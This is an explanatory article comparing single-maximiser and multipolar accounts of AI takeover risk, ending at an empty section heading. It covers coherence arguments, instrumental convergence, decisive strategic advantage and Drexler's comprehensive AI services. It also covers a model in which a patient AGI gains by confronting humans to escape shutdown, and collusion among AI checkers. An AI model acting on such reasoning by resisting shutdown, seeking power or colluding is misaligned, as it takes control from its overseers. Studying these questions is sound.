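# Single-maximiser and multipolar models of long-term AI outcomes

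## One AI or many: the two pictures and the terms they use

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence describe two broad pictures of how people might lose control of the future. In the first, a company builds a single AI system that outperforms people at research, strategy and persuasion, and the system turns out to have a goal that its makers did not intend. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the stereotype as a system that aims for a long-run future with a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish. Since people would interfere, the system takes control of the world and runs it for its own purpose.

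In the other picture, no single system takes over. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes such a future in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Competing companies automate their management and then their engineering, because companies that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Goods stay cheap and plentiful for years. By the time people agree that this activity is working against their interests, they depend on it too heavily to shut it down, and eventually the resources they need to survive run out.

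Both stories have the same outcome, but they suggest different remedies. In the paperclip story, a system with a better goal would have prevented the disaster. Critch thinks that in the story of the companies, aligning or shutting down individual systems may not be enough, because competition would push other systems and companies to take the same steps.

### The basic terms

In this literature, a system's goal is whatever its plans aim at. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the phrase "agentic planning" for systems that make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. Goals in this sense can be narrow. For example, a chess program aims at checkmate and has no goals outside the game.

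Saying that a system has a utility function is a much stronger claim. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so the system can rank any two outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser has one such function. For each available action, it multiplies the utility of every possible result by the probability of that result and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose that an AI's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. Plan A yields 100 paperclips for certain, while plan B yields 200 with a probability of 60% and otherwise none. The AI picks plan B, because its expected utility is 120, compared with 100 for plan A.

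EU(A) = 1 × 100 = 100, and EU(B) = 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120

The maximiser picks B, but this choice depends on the shape of its utility function. If utility stopped rising at 100 paperclips, plan B would score only 0.6 × 100 = 60, and the maximiser would pick the safe plan. So a maximiser does not necessarily seek more of something without limit, although the best-known examples do.

The single-maximiser model of AI risk treats advanced AI as one unified expected-utility maximiser facing humanity. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) points out that theorists first developed the expected-utility maximiser as an idealised model of human decision makers. He denies that high intelligence implies pursuing a broad utility function.

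The words "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from the study of international relations, where they describe how many centres of power the world has. Writers on AI differ on what they count. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, count superintelligences: one shapes the future in a unipolar outcome, and several do in a multipolar outcome. Critch counts AI-enabled superpowers, a wider category that can include states. Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), divides multipolar futures into two kinds: an oligopoly of a few AIs, which game theory can handle directly, and a world with almost unlimited numbers of them, where economics and evolutionary theory fit better.

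A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists two powers that such an agency would have. It could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton, and Bostrom even allows for one consisting only of a universal, self-enforcing moral code. A singleton need not be a single maximiser, because it may contain an enormous variety of agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does.

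One way a singleton could form is through a decisive strategic advantage, another of Bostrom's terms. A reader's comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Other authors use the words more loosely. In Critch's "slow" story, most workers at the automated companies are replaced within a few years, and one of the "fast" stories runs into a second year, so much of both would count as "moderate" on Bostrom's scale.

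Intent alignment is a relation between an AI and a particular person or group. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI, A, as aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns A's motives, not its competence. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned. The definition also leaves out everyone other than H, which matters once there are many AIs with different operators.

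*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" more broadly, to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and applies the term to economies and states as well as AI systems. In this sense, every AI could be aligned with its operator while the economy as a whole was not aligned with people.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about the two pictures often run three questions together:

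- Is the AI an expected-utility maximiser?
- Does one AI or power dominate, or do several?
- Is the change fast or slow?

The paperclip story has a single maximiser and a fast takeoff, while the story of the automated companies has several AIs that are not maximisers and a slow takeoff. These features can also be combined in other ways. Critch's post opens with a grid that crosses slow and fast takeoffs with unipolar and multipolar ones, but tells stories only for the multipolar half. Adding the question of whether the AIs are maximisers to the full grid gives eight combinations, none of which is incoherent.

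| Takeoff | With a maximiser | No maximiser needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, unipolar | One self-improving AI takes control within days | A state with a sudden lead in AI technology blocks every rival |
| Slow, unipolar | One AI gathers wealth and political influence over decades until nobody can check it | States gradually build a democratic world republic |
| Fast, multipolar | Several self-improving AIs emerge close together and hold one another in check | Two countries' automatic retaliation systems start a war after a malfunction |
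| Slow, multipolar | Competing AIs, each with its own utility function, share the world for a long period | Automated companies crowd people out of the economy |

The accidental war is Critch's example, and the world republic is Bostrom's. The war example shows that speed does not require a single dominant system. Some cells are surely less likely than others, but that is a judgement about probabilities and does not follow from the definitions. Millidge, for example, doubts that an AI could gather enough wealth or political influence to win a race in which the contestants are months apart.

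Published taxonomies have also begun to separate the questions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats polarity as a separate dimension, alongside others such as intent and linearity. It classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear.

How fast AI systems improve can still be evidence about whether one or many will lead. Millidge argues that a front-runner can leave its rivals behind by improving itself only if the time it takes to double its capability is much shorter than its lead. Millidge wrote in January 2026 that training a successor model commonly took three to six months, which would allow few rounds of improvement in a moderately close race. Those figures make a single winner look less likely, though Millidge leans that way only weakly because future systems may learn without a full retraining.

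Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach what looks like the opposite result. Their simplest model has two AIs, and the one that starts first attacks as soon as it can. Write TT for the length of takeoff, LT for the second AI's lag behind the first, AT for the time an attack takes and DT for the time a defence takes. The attack is complete at TT + AT and the defence at LT + TT + DT. The leader ends up alone if

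TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, which reduces to AT < LT + DT.

Takeoff time cancels out, so a leader that is 60 days ahead and needs 6 days to attack wins whether takeoff lasts an hour or ten years.

The model conflicts with Millidge less than it appears to. It assumes that both takeoffs last equally long, and it holds the other quantities fixed while takeoff time varies. In practice a faster takeoff could change those quantities, since Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that a more advanced AI would need less time to attack or to defend. Speed therefore matters through its effect on what the leader can do with its head start. The model also applies only to strategic, power-seeking AIs that attack automatically, so it can't show whether AIs will be like that.

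One worry in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is that training will produce systems that seek influence. Christiano holds that this could happen inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents. A fast enough takeoff would bring events closer to the stereotype of a lone AI, because the trouble would arise within one laboratory before AI had spread widely, but the underlying problem would be much the same.

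### What a model is for

All of these pictures simplify a messier reality, and they are better judged by whether they serve their purpose than by what they leave out. People use models of AI risk to predict what will happen, explain why and choose what to do about it, and a model can be good for one of these and poor for another.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, for example, has only two AIs, with fixed roles and no bargaining, and an attack succeeds if and only if the defence is unfinished. Events are unlikely to follow the model closely, but it can still help someone choose between interventions because it identifies quantities worth changing, such as the leader's head start and the time a defence takes.

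Critch compares two ways of explaining an outcome, one that focuses on agents and one that focuses on the processes running through them. He likens them to chemistry and biology as descriptions of the human body. If the automated companies destroyed humanity, one true account would list the many agents that contributed, and another would cite competitive pressure to produce. The accounts are compatible but draw attention to different interventions. The first suggests giving every AI a strong preference against human extinction, and the second suggests making competition less intense. Critch thinks both kinds of intervention are valuable and arguably necessary.

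The single-maximiser model should also be judged separately for each use. A team that designs safeguards as though an AI will exploit every gap may end up with better safeguards, even if real systems are far less single-minded. The model can therefore help people choose actions even if it predicts badly. But it is a poor guide for a regulator who wants to know how rivalry between companies affects safety, because it contains no rivals.

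### Timeline

The main statements of the accounts appeared in this order:

- 2014: Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, compares humanity's dependence on a future machine superintelligence with the gorillas' present dependence on humans, and asks what initial conditions would make an intelligence explosion survivable. In the reconstruction by *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a central premise is that some superintelligent agent would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.
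- January 2019: Drexler proposes comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model in which general intelligence takes the form of an expanding set of task-focused services. Agents are one class of product among the services, and progress does not depend on them.
- March 2019: Christiano argues that failure will probably not look like a sudden takeover by one malicious system. The essay describes a slow drift towards whatever is easy to measure, and influence-seeking systems that could turn that drift into a sudden breakdown.
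- 2021: Critch coins "robust agent-agnostic process" (RAAP) for a process that tends to the same result whichever agents carry out its steps.
- January 2025: Kulveit and colleagues set out gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state, and human influence declines with it. They argue that this could happen without any coordinated power-seeking by AIs, and that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient to stop it.
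- December 2025: Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe patchwork AGI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for a system that can do any task humans routinely do; a patchwork reaches that level through many narrower agents that pass work to one another. It could form gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better way of coordinating the agents.

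The later accounts have not displaced the earlier picture. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, observe that most current safety methods were developed with a single powerful system in mind. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) finds the same focus in how the field measures progress, since the standard benchmarks test single models. The gradual accounts have also drawn critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms behind two of them, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues.

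## One superintelligent maximiser: the classic argument

The classic argument for an AI takeover runs in five steps:

1. As AI agents become more capable, they stop making choices that leave them worse off by their own standards. Their choices become coherent.
2. A coherent agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility.
3. Most open-ended goals give a maximiser reason to gather resources and to keep itself running.
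4. An agent that pulls ahead of all others fast enough gains a decisive strategic advantage.
5. The winner pursues its own goal without effective opposition, and that goal settles the future.

In papers from 2007 and 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that coherence leads an AI to seek resources. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known source for the steps about a decisive advantage and its consequences. Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, which Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) summarises as the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship. An AI could therefore be very good at planning and still pursue something worthless to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the current statement of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

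### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The link between coherence and expected utility comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
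- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers any gamble between X and some third lottery Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

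An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

Here EU(X) is the expected utility of X. The utilities come from the agent's own preferences, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Suppose the worst outcome is no paperclips and the best is 200. If the agent is indifferent between 100 paperclips for certain and a 70% chance of 200 (otherwise none), then 100 paperclips have a utility of 0.7.

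The theorem therefore compactly describes consistent preferences. It does not limit what the agent can want, and it does not show that breaking an axiom leaves the agent worse off. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that breaking one does.

### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with A and $100. A trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and collects $1 each time. The agent now has A again, but only $97. After 33 rounds it has A and $1. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

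*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends each of the four axioms with arguments of this kind. Gustafsson finds the pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but does not say the same of the one for continuity. The agents in these arguments know in advance which trades they will face, so surprise cannot explain their losses.

Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires. Writers on AI risk use the same arguments to predict that a sufficiently advanced agent would notice it was losing money for nothing and change until it satisfied the axioms. Two objections to this prediction have drawn the most discussion.

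### Shah: every policy maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that "maximises expected utility" is too weak a description to be alarming. Take any policy, meaning a rule that fixes what an agent does after each possible history of events. Then define a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

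An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score, so it maximises U perfectly. But the policy could belong to a robot that only twitches. That robot has no use for money or power and would not resist shutdown.

The same reasoning answers the money-pump argument. An agent that pays $3 in total to trade A for C, C for B, and B for A has wasted its money if it cares only about which item it ends up with. But if it cares about the sequence of trades, it may have got what it wanted. Calling the agent incoherent therefore requires an assumption about what it values.

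*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a connection, which she describes as a pressure towards goal-directedness. Another reply is that developers reward AI systems for results, so a system that traded in circles would score badly, and training would remove the habit along with any odd preference for circular histories.

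The appeal to training is a good reason to expect AIs that care about outcomes. But it is a claim about how people build AI, and the theorem adds little to it. Shah takes a similar position, writing in the comments on a later essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that there are plausible arguments for expecting goal-directed AI, and that they do not rest on coherence.

### Thornley: agents with gaps in their preferences

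That essay, *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), disputes an earlier step in the argument. Many writers had cited theorems as showing that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems and found that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

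Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer that option. Many people would still prefer neither, and Thornley says they have a preferential gap between the two. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

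There is a money pump aimed at these agents too. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It may swap both for the album and then swap the album for the egg alone, because it does not prefer what it has to what it is offered in either trade. It has then lost a dollar for nothing. But its preferences never forced it to make either trade, and Thornley describes a policy that protects it, under which the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent therefore keeps the album once it has given up the egg and the dollar. Thornley shows that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

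Part of the argument that followed was about what counts as a coherence theorem. Shah gave a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump must have preferences without cycles, and suggested that this was a coherence theorem. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than satisfying the four axioms. Shah then agreed that no coherence theorem exists in Thornley's sense, but found that sense strange.

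Other replies are more substantive. Real agents rarely know what offers are coming, and an agent that valued the egg and the album at exactly some sum of money would not need to know. Critics also point out that an agent that remembers its past choices and sticks to them may look from outside as though it had complete preferences. These replies give reason to think complete preferences are more likely in practice, but they do not restore the theorem.

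### Why approximate goals may be enough

Defenders of the classic argument can give up the theorem and keep most of their conclusion, because an agent with one trivial gap in its preferences would behave almost exactly like a maximiser. Thornley accepts this for a single gap, but notes that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that an agent with many might behave quite differently.

The reasons for wanting resources do not depend on perfect consistency either. People break the axioms, yet most still seek money and avoid danger. On this view, the argument requires only that an AI choose plans for their long-run results in many kinds of situation.

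It is less clear that this weaker property supports as strong a conclusion. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that the term "goal-directed" is ambiguous. Markets and training may well favour AIs that are goal-directed in some sense, but perhaps not in the sense that implies a drive to control everything. A system could work hard at each task its owner sets and have no plans for the rest of the world.

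### Instrumental convergence

According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, certain means would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the usual list: self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. Keeping one's current goals is the least obvious of these. A paperclip maximiser that let someone turn it into a paperclip minimiser would probably end up with fewer paperclips, so by its present standards it should resist the change.

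Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe requires much more than the usefulness of power. It also requires that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance, because Thorstad has other values that weigh against it.

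A defender can answer that a misaligned AI would lack scruples. Thorstad responds that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that the gain outweighed it. The danger therefore depends largely on how badly training goes wrong, which can't be inferred from instrumental convergence.

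Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the thesis mathematically in 2021. In a simplified version of their reasoning, an agent can enter either a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or a room with three states, where it can settle in whichever it likes. If four different rewards are assigned to the four states, the highest reward is in the room in three-quarters of the possible arrangements, and in those a patient agent avoids shutdown.

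Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can count sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same counting implies that most agents would choose to go there, which would easily solve the safety problem. If a clever agent would see that Dreamland is just shutdown with more states, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. This seems a serious problem for the counting argument, though not for the simpler claim that a system usually needs to keep running to finish its work.

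Tarsney defends a more general version, in which an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, a maximiser with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick the first. If the first situation extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly pick it, and will accept some risk to get there.

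The prediction can fail when a choice opens some options and closes others, as most real choices do. Tarsney proves this with an example, given here for four outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent's utilities | Option one | Option two |
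|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the other three are worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the other three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please takes option one and one that is hard to please takes option two, so nobody can say which option "power-seeking" favours without knowing something about the agent's goals.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser can do better, whatever its goals, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about an agent with a good chance of controlling everything. Tarsney thinks it may be relatively uninformative in a world of many powers, where even the strongest cannot hope for such control and seeking it is risky.

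This makes the steps of the classic argument depend on one another more than the list suggests. A decisive strategic advantage is usually presented as something a power-seeking AI would win. On Tarsney's analysis, the prospect of winning it is also a large part of the reason to expect power-seeking. If no AI ever gets close to such an advantage, both steps become weaker.

Millidge's comparison of lead and doubling time can be put as a formula. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage over an equally fast follower is

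2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

If capability doubles every week, a leader ten weeks ahead is 1,024 times as capable as its closest rival. The same lead makes it only about 1.4 times as capable if doubling takes twenty weeks, so the classic argument relies on a fast takeoff. Even the larger ratio does not guarantee control of the world, since rivals may have defences that take fewer resources than an attack.

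Some versions of the argument assume that the AI is able to dominate humanity. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) stipulates such an AGI and argues that, if it is misaligned, it has good reason to dominate humanity because power is useful. This assumption isolates the question of motive but leaves open how likely any system is to become that powerful.

According to Steven Adler's review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is possible, and that with enough attempts people could succeed by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did. They want development to halt because they worry that a failed attempt with a superintelligence would leave nobody in a position to try again. The book's story features a single leading AI, Sable, but in an online supplement, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they write that it makes no real difference whether one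 AI or a collection carries out the plan. This claim depends on whether several AIs would act together, by merging or striking a bargain.

### A model of one AGI and one human authority

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when a single AGI would gain by seizing control from a single human authority. The AGI earns a reward r in each time step while it runs. It discounts the future by a factor γ, so a reward one step away is worth γ times as much as the same reward now. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability p in each step. If it confronts them, it pays a cost C once, forgoes that step's reward and then runs forever. The two policies are worth

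V(cooperate) = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

V(confront) = −C + γr / (1 − γ).

The AGI confronts if the second value is higher. With r set to 1, the formulas give these results:

| Patience γ | Shutdown risk p | Value of cooperating | Value of confronting, before cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | None |
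| 0.99 | 0 | 100 | 99 | None |

The first three rows are Saklakov's examples, and the last follows from the same formulas. A patient AGI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1% risk of shutdown, while a short-sighted one would not confront even at no cost. Saklakov also states that a misaligned AGI will almost always have an incentive to confront, but the numbers support only the narrower claim that the incentive depends on patience, risk and cost.

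Saklakov then lets the humans respond. They can trust the AGI or shut it down first, and both sides know each other's incentives. If the AGI would lose by confronting the humans, there is an equilibrium in which it cooperates and they trust it. If it would lose nothing, that equilibrium disappears, because the humans expect betrayal and shut the AGI down first.

The last row of the table shows a limit of the model. Without a risk of shutdown, even a very patient AGI has no reason to confront anyone, because it gets the same reward after a takeover as before. The model captures self-preservation but leaves out the gain from extra resources, which is half of the classic argument. Its treatment of alignment is also weak, because it defines an aligned AGI as one for which C is enormous, and the result that such an AGI never confronts anyone follows from that definition.

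Takeovers in the model always succeed. If a failed attempt instead led to immediate shutdown, the AGI in the first row, facing a cost of 1, would need a chance of success above about 52% for a takeover to be worthwhile. An AGI with a decisive strategic advantage would easily exceed that threshold, but one with capable rivals might not. Saklakov has no formal results for several AGIs or human groups, only the conjecture that a single AGI with something to gain from a takeover could destabilise the rest.

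## Comprehensive AI services: general capability without one general agent

The classic argument starts from an agent that is already good at nearly everything. In his 2019 report, Drexler asks how people would develop such ability, and argues that they could have all of it without building such an agent. He calls his alternative comprehensive AI services (CAIS), and describes advanced AI as a growing range of systems that each do a job on request.

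According to Shah's summary of Drexler's report, a service is an AI system whose task has limits on the result it must deliver, the resources it may use and the time it may take. A service that translates medical papers, for example, may need to know a great deal of medicine, but its job is over when it has translated the text.

### Improvement without a self

Drexler argues that if AI keeps advancing, it will be able to take over more and more human tasks, including those that make up AI research, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips. None of these tasks requires a system that is good at everything. When Drexler wrote, researchers had already used machine learning to find better network designs and training methods, although people still had to define the range of designs to search.

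The improvements reinforce each other. A better training algorithm yields a better chip-design system, whose chips speed up the next search for algorithms. This could become an intelligence explosion without any program rewriting itself. Research systems produce better components, which developers use to build the next research systems.

The picture depends on separating learning from competence. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. Similarly, developers can train a system, freeze it, and then test and release the frozen version. Drexler thinks competition favours this arrangement, and gives self-driving cars as an example. If N cars pool their experience, they gather a given amount in 1/N of the time one car would need, and each car's share of the training cost is also 1/N. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete.

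The word "comprehensive" means that the services together cover every kind of task, much as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence". They can do this because one of the services is developing new services. When no existing system can do a task, this service trains a new system or combines existing ones. The collection can therefore do anything a general agent could do, even if no single service can.

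### One design project from request to review

Suppose that a weather agency wants a new satellite. Under Drexler's model, the project might go like this:

1. A conversational system discusses the agency's needs, and another system turns them into technical specifications, with a cost limit and a launch date.
2. Several design systems propose competing satellites. Simulators test the proposals, critics look for flaws, and a model of human approval flags features that people would probably object to.
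3. Officials compare the best options, with their costs, benefits and risks, and choose one.
4. Separate systems design the antenna, write the flight software and order the parts. Each has its own budget, authority and deadline.
5. Monitoring systems compare the results with the plan. Officials revise the plan, and developers use the experience to improve the next version of each system.

None of these systems has the job of getting the satellite into orbit at all costs. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on a later series of articles, Drexler points out that human institutions already work this way, and have reached the Moon although no one person understood the whole project. He also argues that the problem of AIs resisting correction doesn't arise here, because the plan includes provisions for revising it. The checks work only if planners and critics don't collude,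 and he thinks designers can prevent collusion by keeping them diverse.

The officials' choice looks like the slowest step. Drexler concedes that people will hand over decisions that need a very fast response, such as launching a defensive missile. But he thinks strategic decisions usually leave time to deliberate, and that a system that could make an excellent decision could equally suggest several excellent options. Leaders can also approve rules for a rapid response in advance, as American nuclear planners have done for decades. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority.

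### Rationality without broad goals

Drexler points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little of an agent. This matters for the possible objection that a really good service would have to be an expected-utility maximiser, and would therefore be dangerous. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a good service should satisfy the axioms, but an agent that never does anything also satisfies them, and so does one that is indifferent between all outcomes. An agent that acts only once satisfies them because it never makes a second choice that could contradict the first. A translator that simply maps one text to another cannot violate them, however much it knows about the world.

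This resembles Shah's point about the twitching robot, except that some of Drexler's examples are useful machines. Drexler also denies that a collection of rational services must have a utility function of its own.

Drexler then uses the orthogonality thesis against the classic argument. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one page by noon. Hoarding resources or ensuring its own survival would waste such a system's effort. Instrumental convergence applies to goals that extend indefinitely into the future.

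A narrow subject is not enough to make a goal bounded. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, from around 1990, that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The limits have to cover resources and time. To take an invented example, suppose that a service using r units of computing gets the score

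S(r) = 1 − 1/r − 0.01r.

The first two terms give the quality of the work, which approaches 1 as r grows, and the last is a penalty for the computing used. The score peaks at 0.8 when r is 10 and is slightly below zero when r is 100, so even a perfect maximiser of this score would stop at 10 units.

The restraint holds only if the score penalizes the use of every resource available to the system. If the service could use outside computers without a penalty, it would have an incentive to do so. The orthogonality thesis also shows only that bounded superintelligent systems are possible. Whether developers will build them instead of more ambitious systems depends on what they stand to gain.

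### The value of agents and the risks of services

Drexler disputes two common arguments that general agents are inevitable. The first is that self-improving AI will turn into one, but in his account of research, nothing improves itself. The second is that agents would be too valuable to resist. He replies that customers pay for services. Someone may want a spacecraft designed and someone else a patient cared for, but neither needs one system that does both. A general agent would need all the same abilities, so combining them would hide the complexity without removing it. Separate components are also easier to test, and developers can use one to check another.

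This argument is about incentives. Drexler still thinks somebody will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. Advanced services would also make them easier to build.

Drexler lists several other risks. Criminals and hostile states could use the services, and lawful uses could still destroy jobs and privacy. Companies could sell products that harm people who enjoy them, as addictive games do now. A group of services could begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He sees a particularly difficult problem in systems that people deliberately give an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible.

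The report mixes forecasts with advice. On the main subjects they divide roughly as follows:

| Subject | Forecast | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Automation will spread task by task and could become very fast | Keep people in charge of applications, where mistakes affect the world |
| Order of arrival | Superhuman services will exist, or easily could, before general agents | Use the services to prepare defences against dangerous agents |
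| Design | Developers will keep building systems from specialised parts | Adopt guidelines that favour bounded tasks and independent checks |
| Strategy | Senior decision makers will keep their authority | Have AI systems propose several options |

Drexler considers it fortunate that the two columns agree, since people more readily take advice that fits what they already do. But this makes the advice depend on the forecasts. If general agents turn out to be more profitable, developers will follow the guidelines only if someone forces them to. The words "or easily could" turn a prediction into a claim about what is possible, which could be true even if developers built agents first.

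### Would agents outcompete services?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs that act will beat AIs that only advise, partly because people are slow. If human approval takes a share h of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the process by at most a factor of 1/h. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for a person can therefore at most double its speed. People also lose their ability to contribute. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing through human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

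Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn, since it can choose which data to study and how long to think about each problem. This is a stronger objection to AIs that only answer questions than to Drexler's services, because some of those services act. For example, a system that chooses its own training data for one research task, within a budget, is still a service.

The point about people is harder to answer. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, develops it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), arguing that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's way of carrying it out. The company's AIs may then merge into a single system with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. The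 comparison with chess is limited, though, because chess players agree about what counts as winning, while officials often disagree about what they want, and better advice does not settle those disagreements.

Ngo also doubts that complex work can be divided neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it throughout, and it is hard to see how separate services would share that job. Shah points to end-to-end training, in which developers train a single network on the whole task instead of designing the intermediate steps. This approach had already outperformed more structured methods in computer vision and language processing. Both Ngo and Shah expected services to come first but unified agents to outperform them eventually.

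Drexler replies that general ability covers many different tasks, so there is no single end-to-end task to train on. Specialised components can also learn from a wider range of situations. A driving system trained only on roads would seldom encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds.

Language models have since partly met each side's expectations. One network, trained mostly to predict text, can translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems for such jobs, and that language models significantly weakened his claim that a general agent would be more complex to build. But he observed that developers adapt these general models to narrow roles through instructions and further training, and that the models' generality makes this easier.

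Users may also ask for agents. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book, that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. A person who wants to get rich without supervising anything could gain from an open-ended agent, even if the economy as a whole would do as well without one. "No compelling value" therefore seems too strong, and by 2023 Drexler thought developers would probably build general agents.

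### Could the services add up to an agent?

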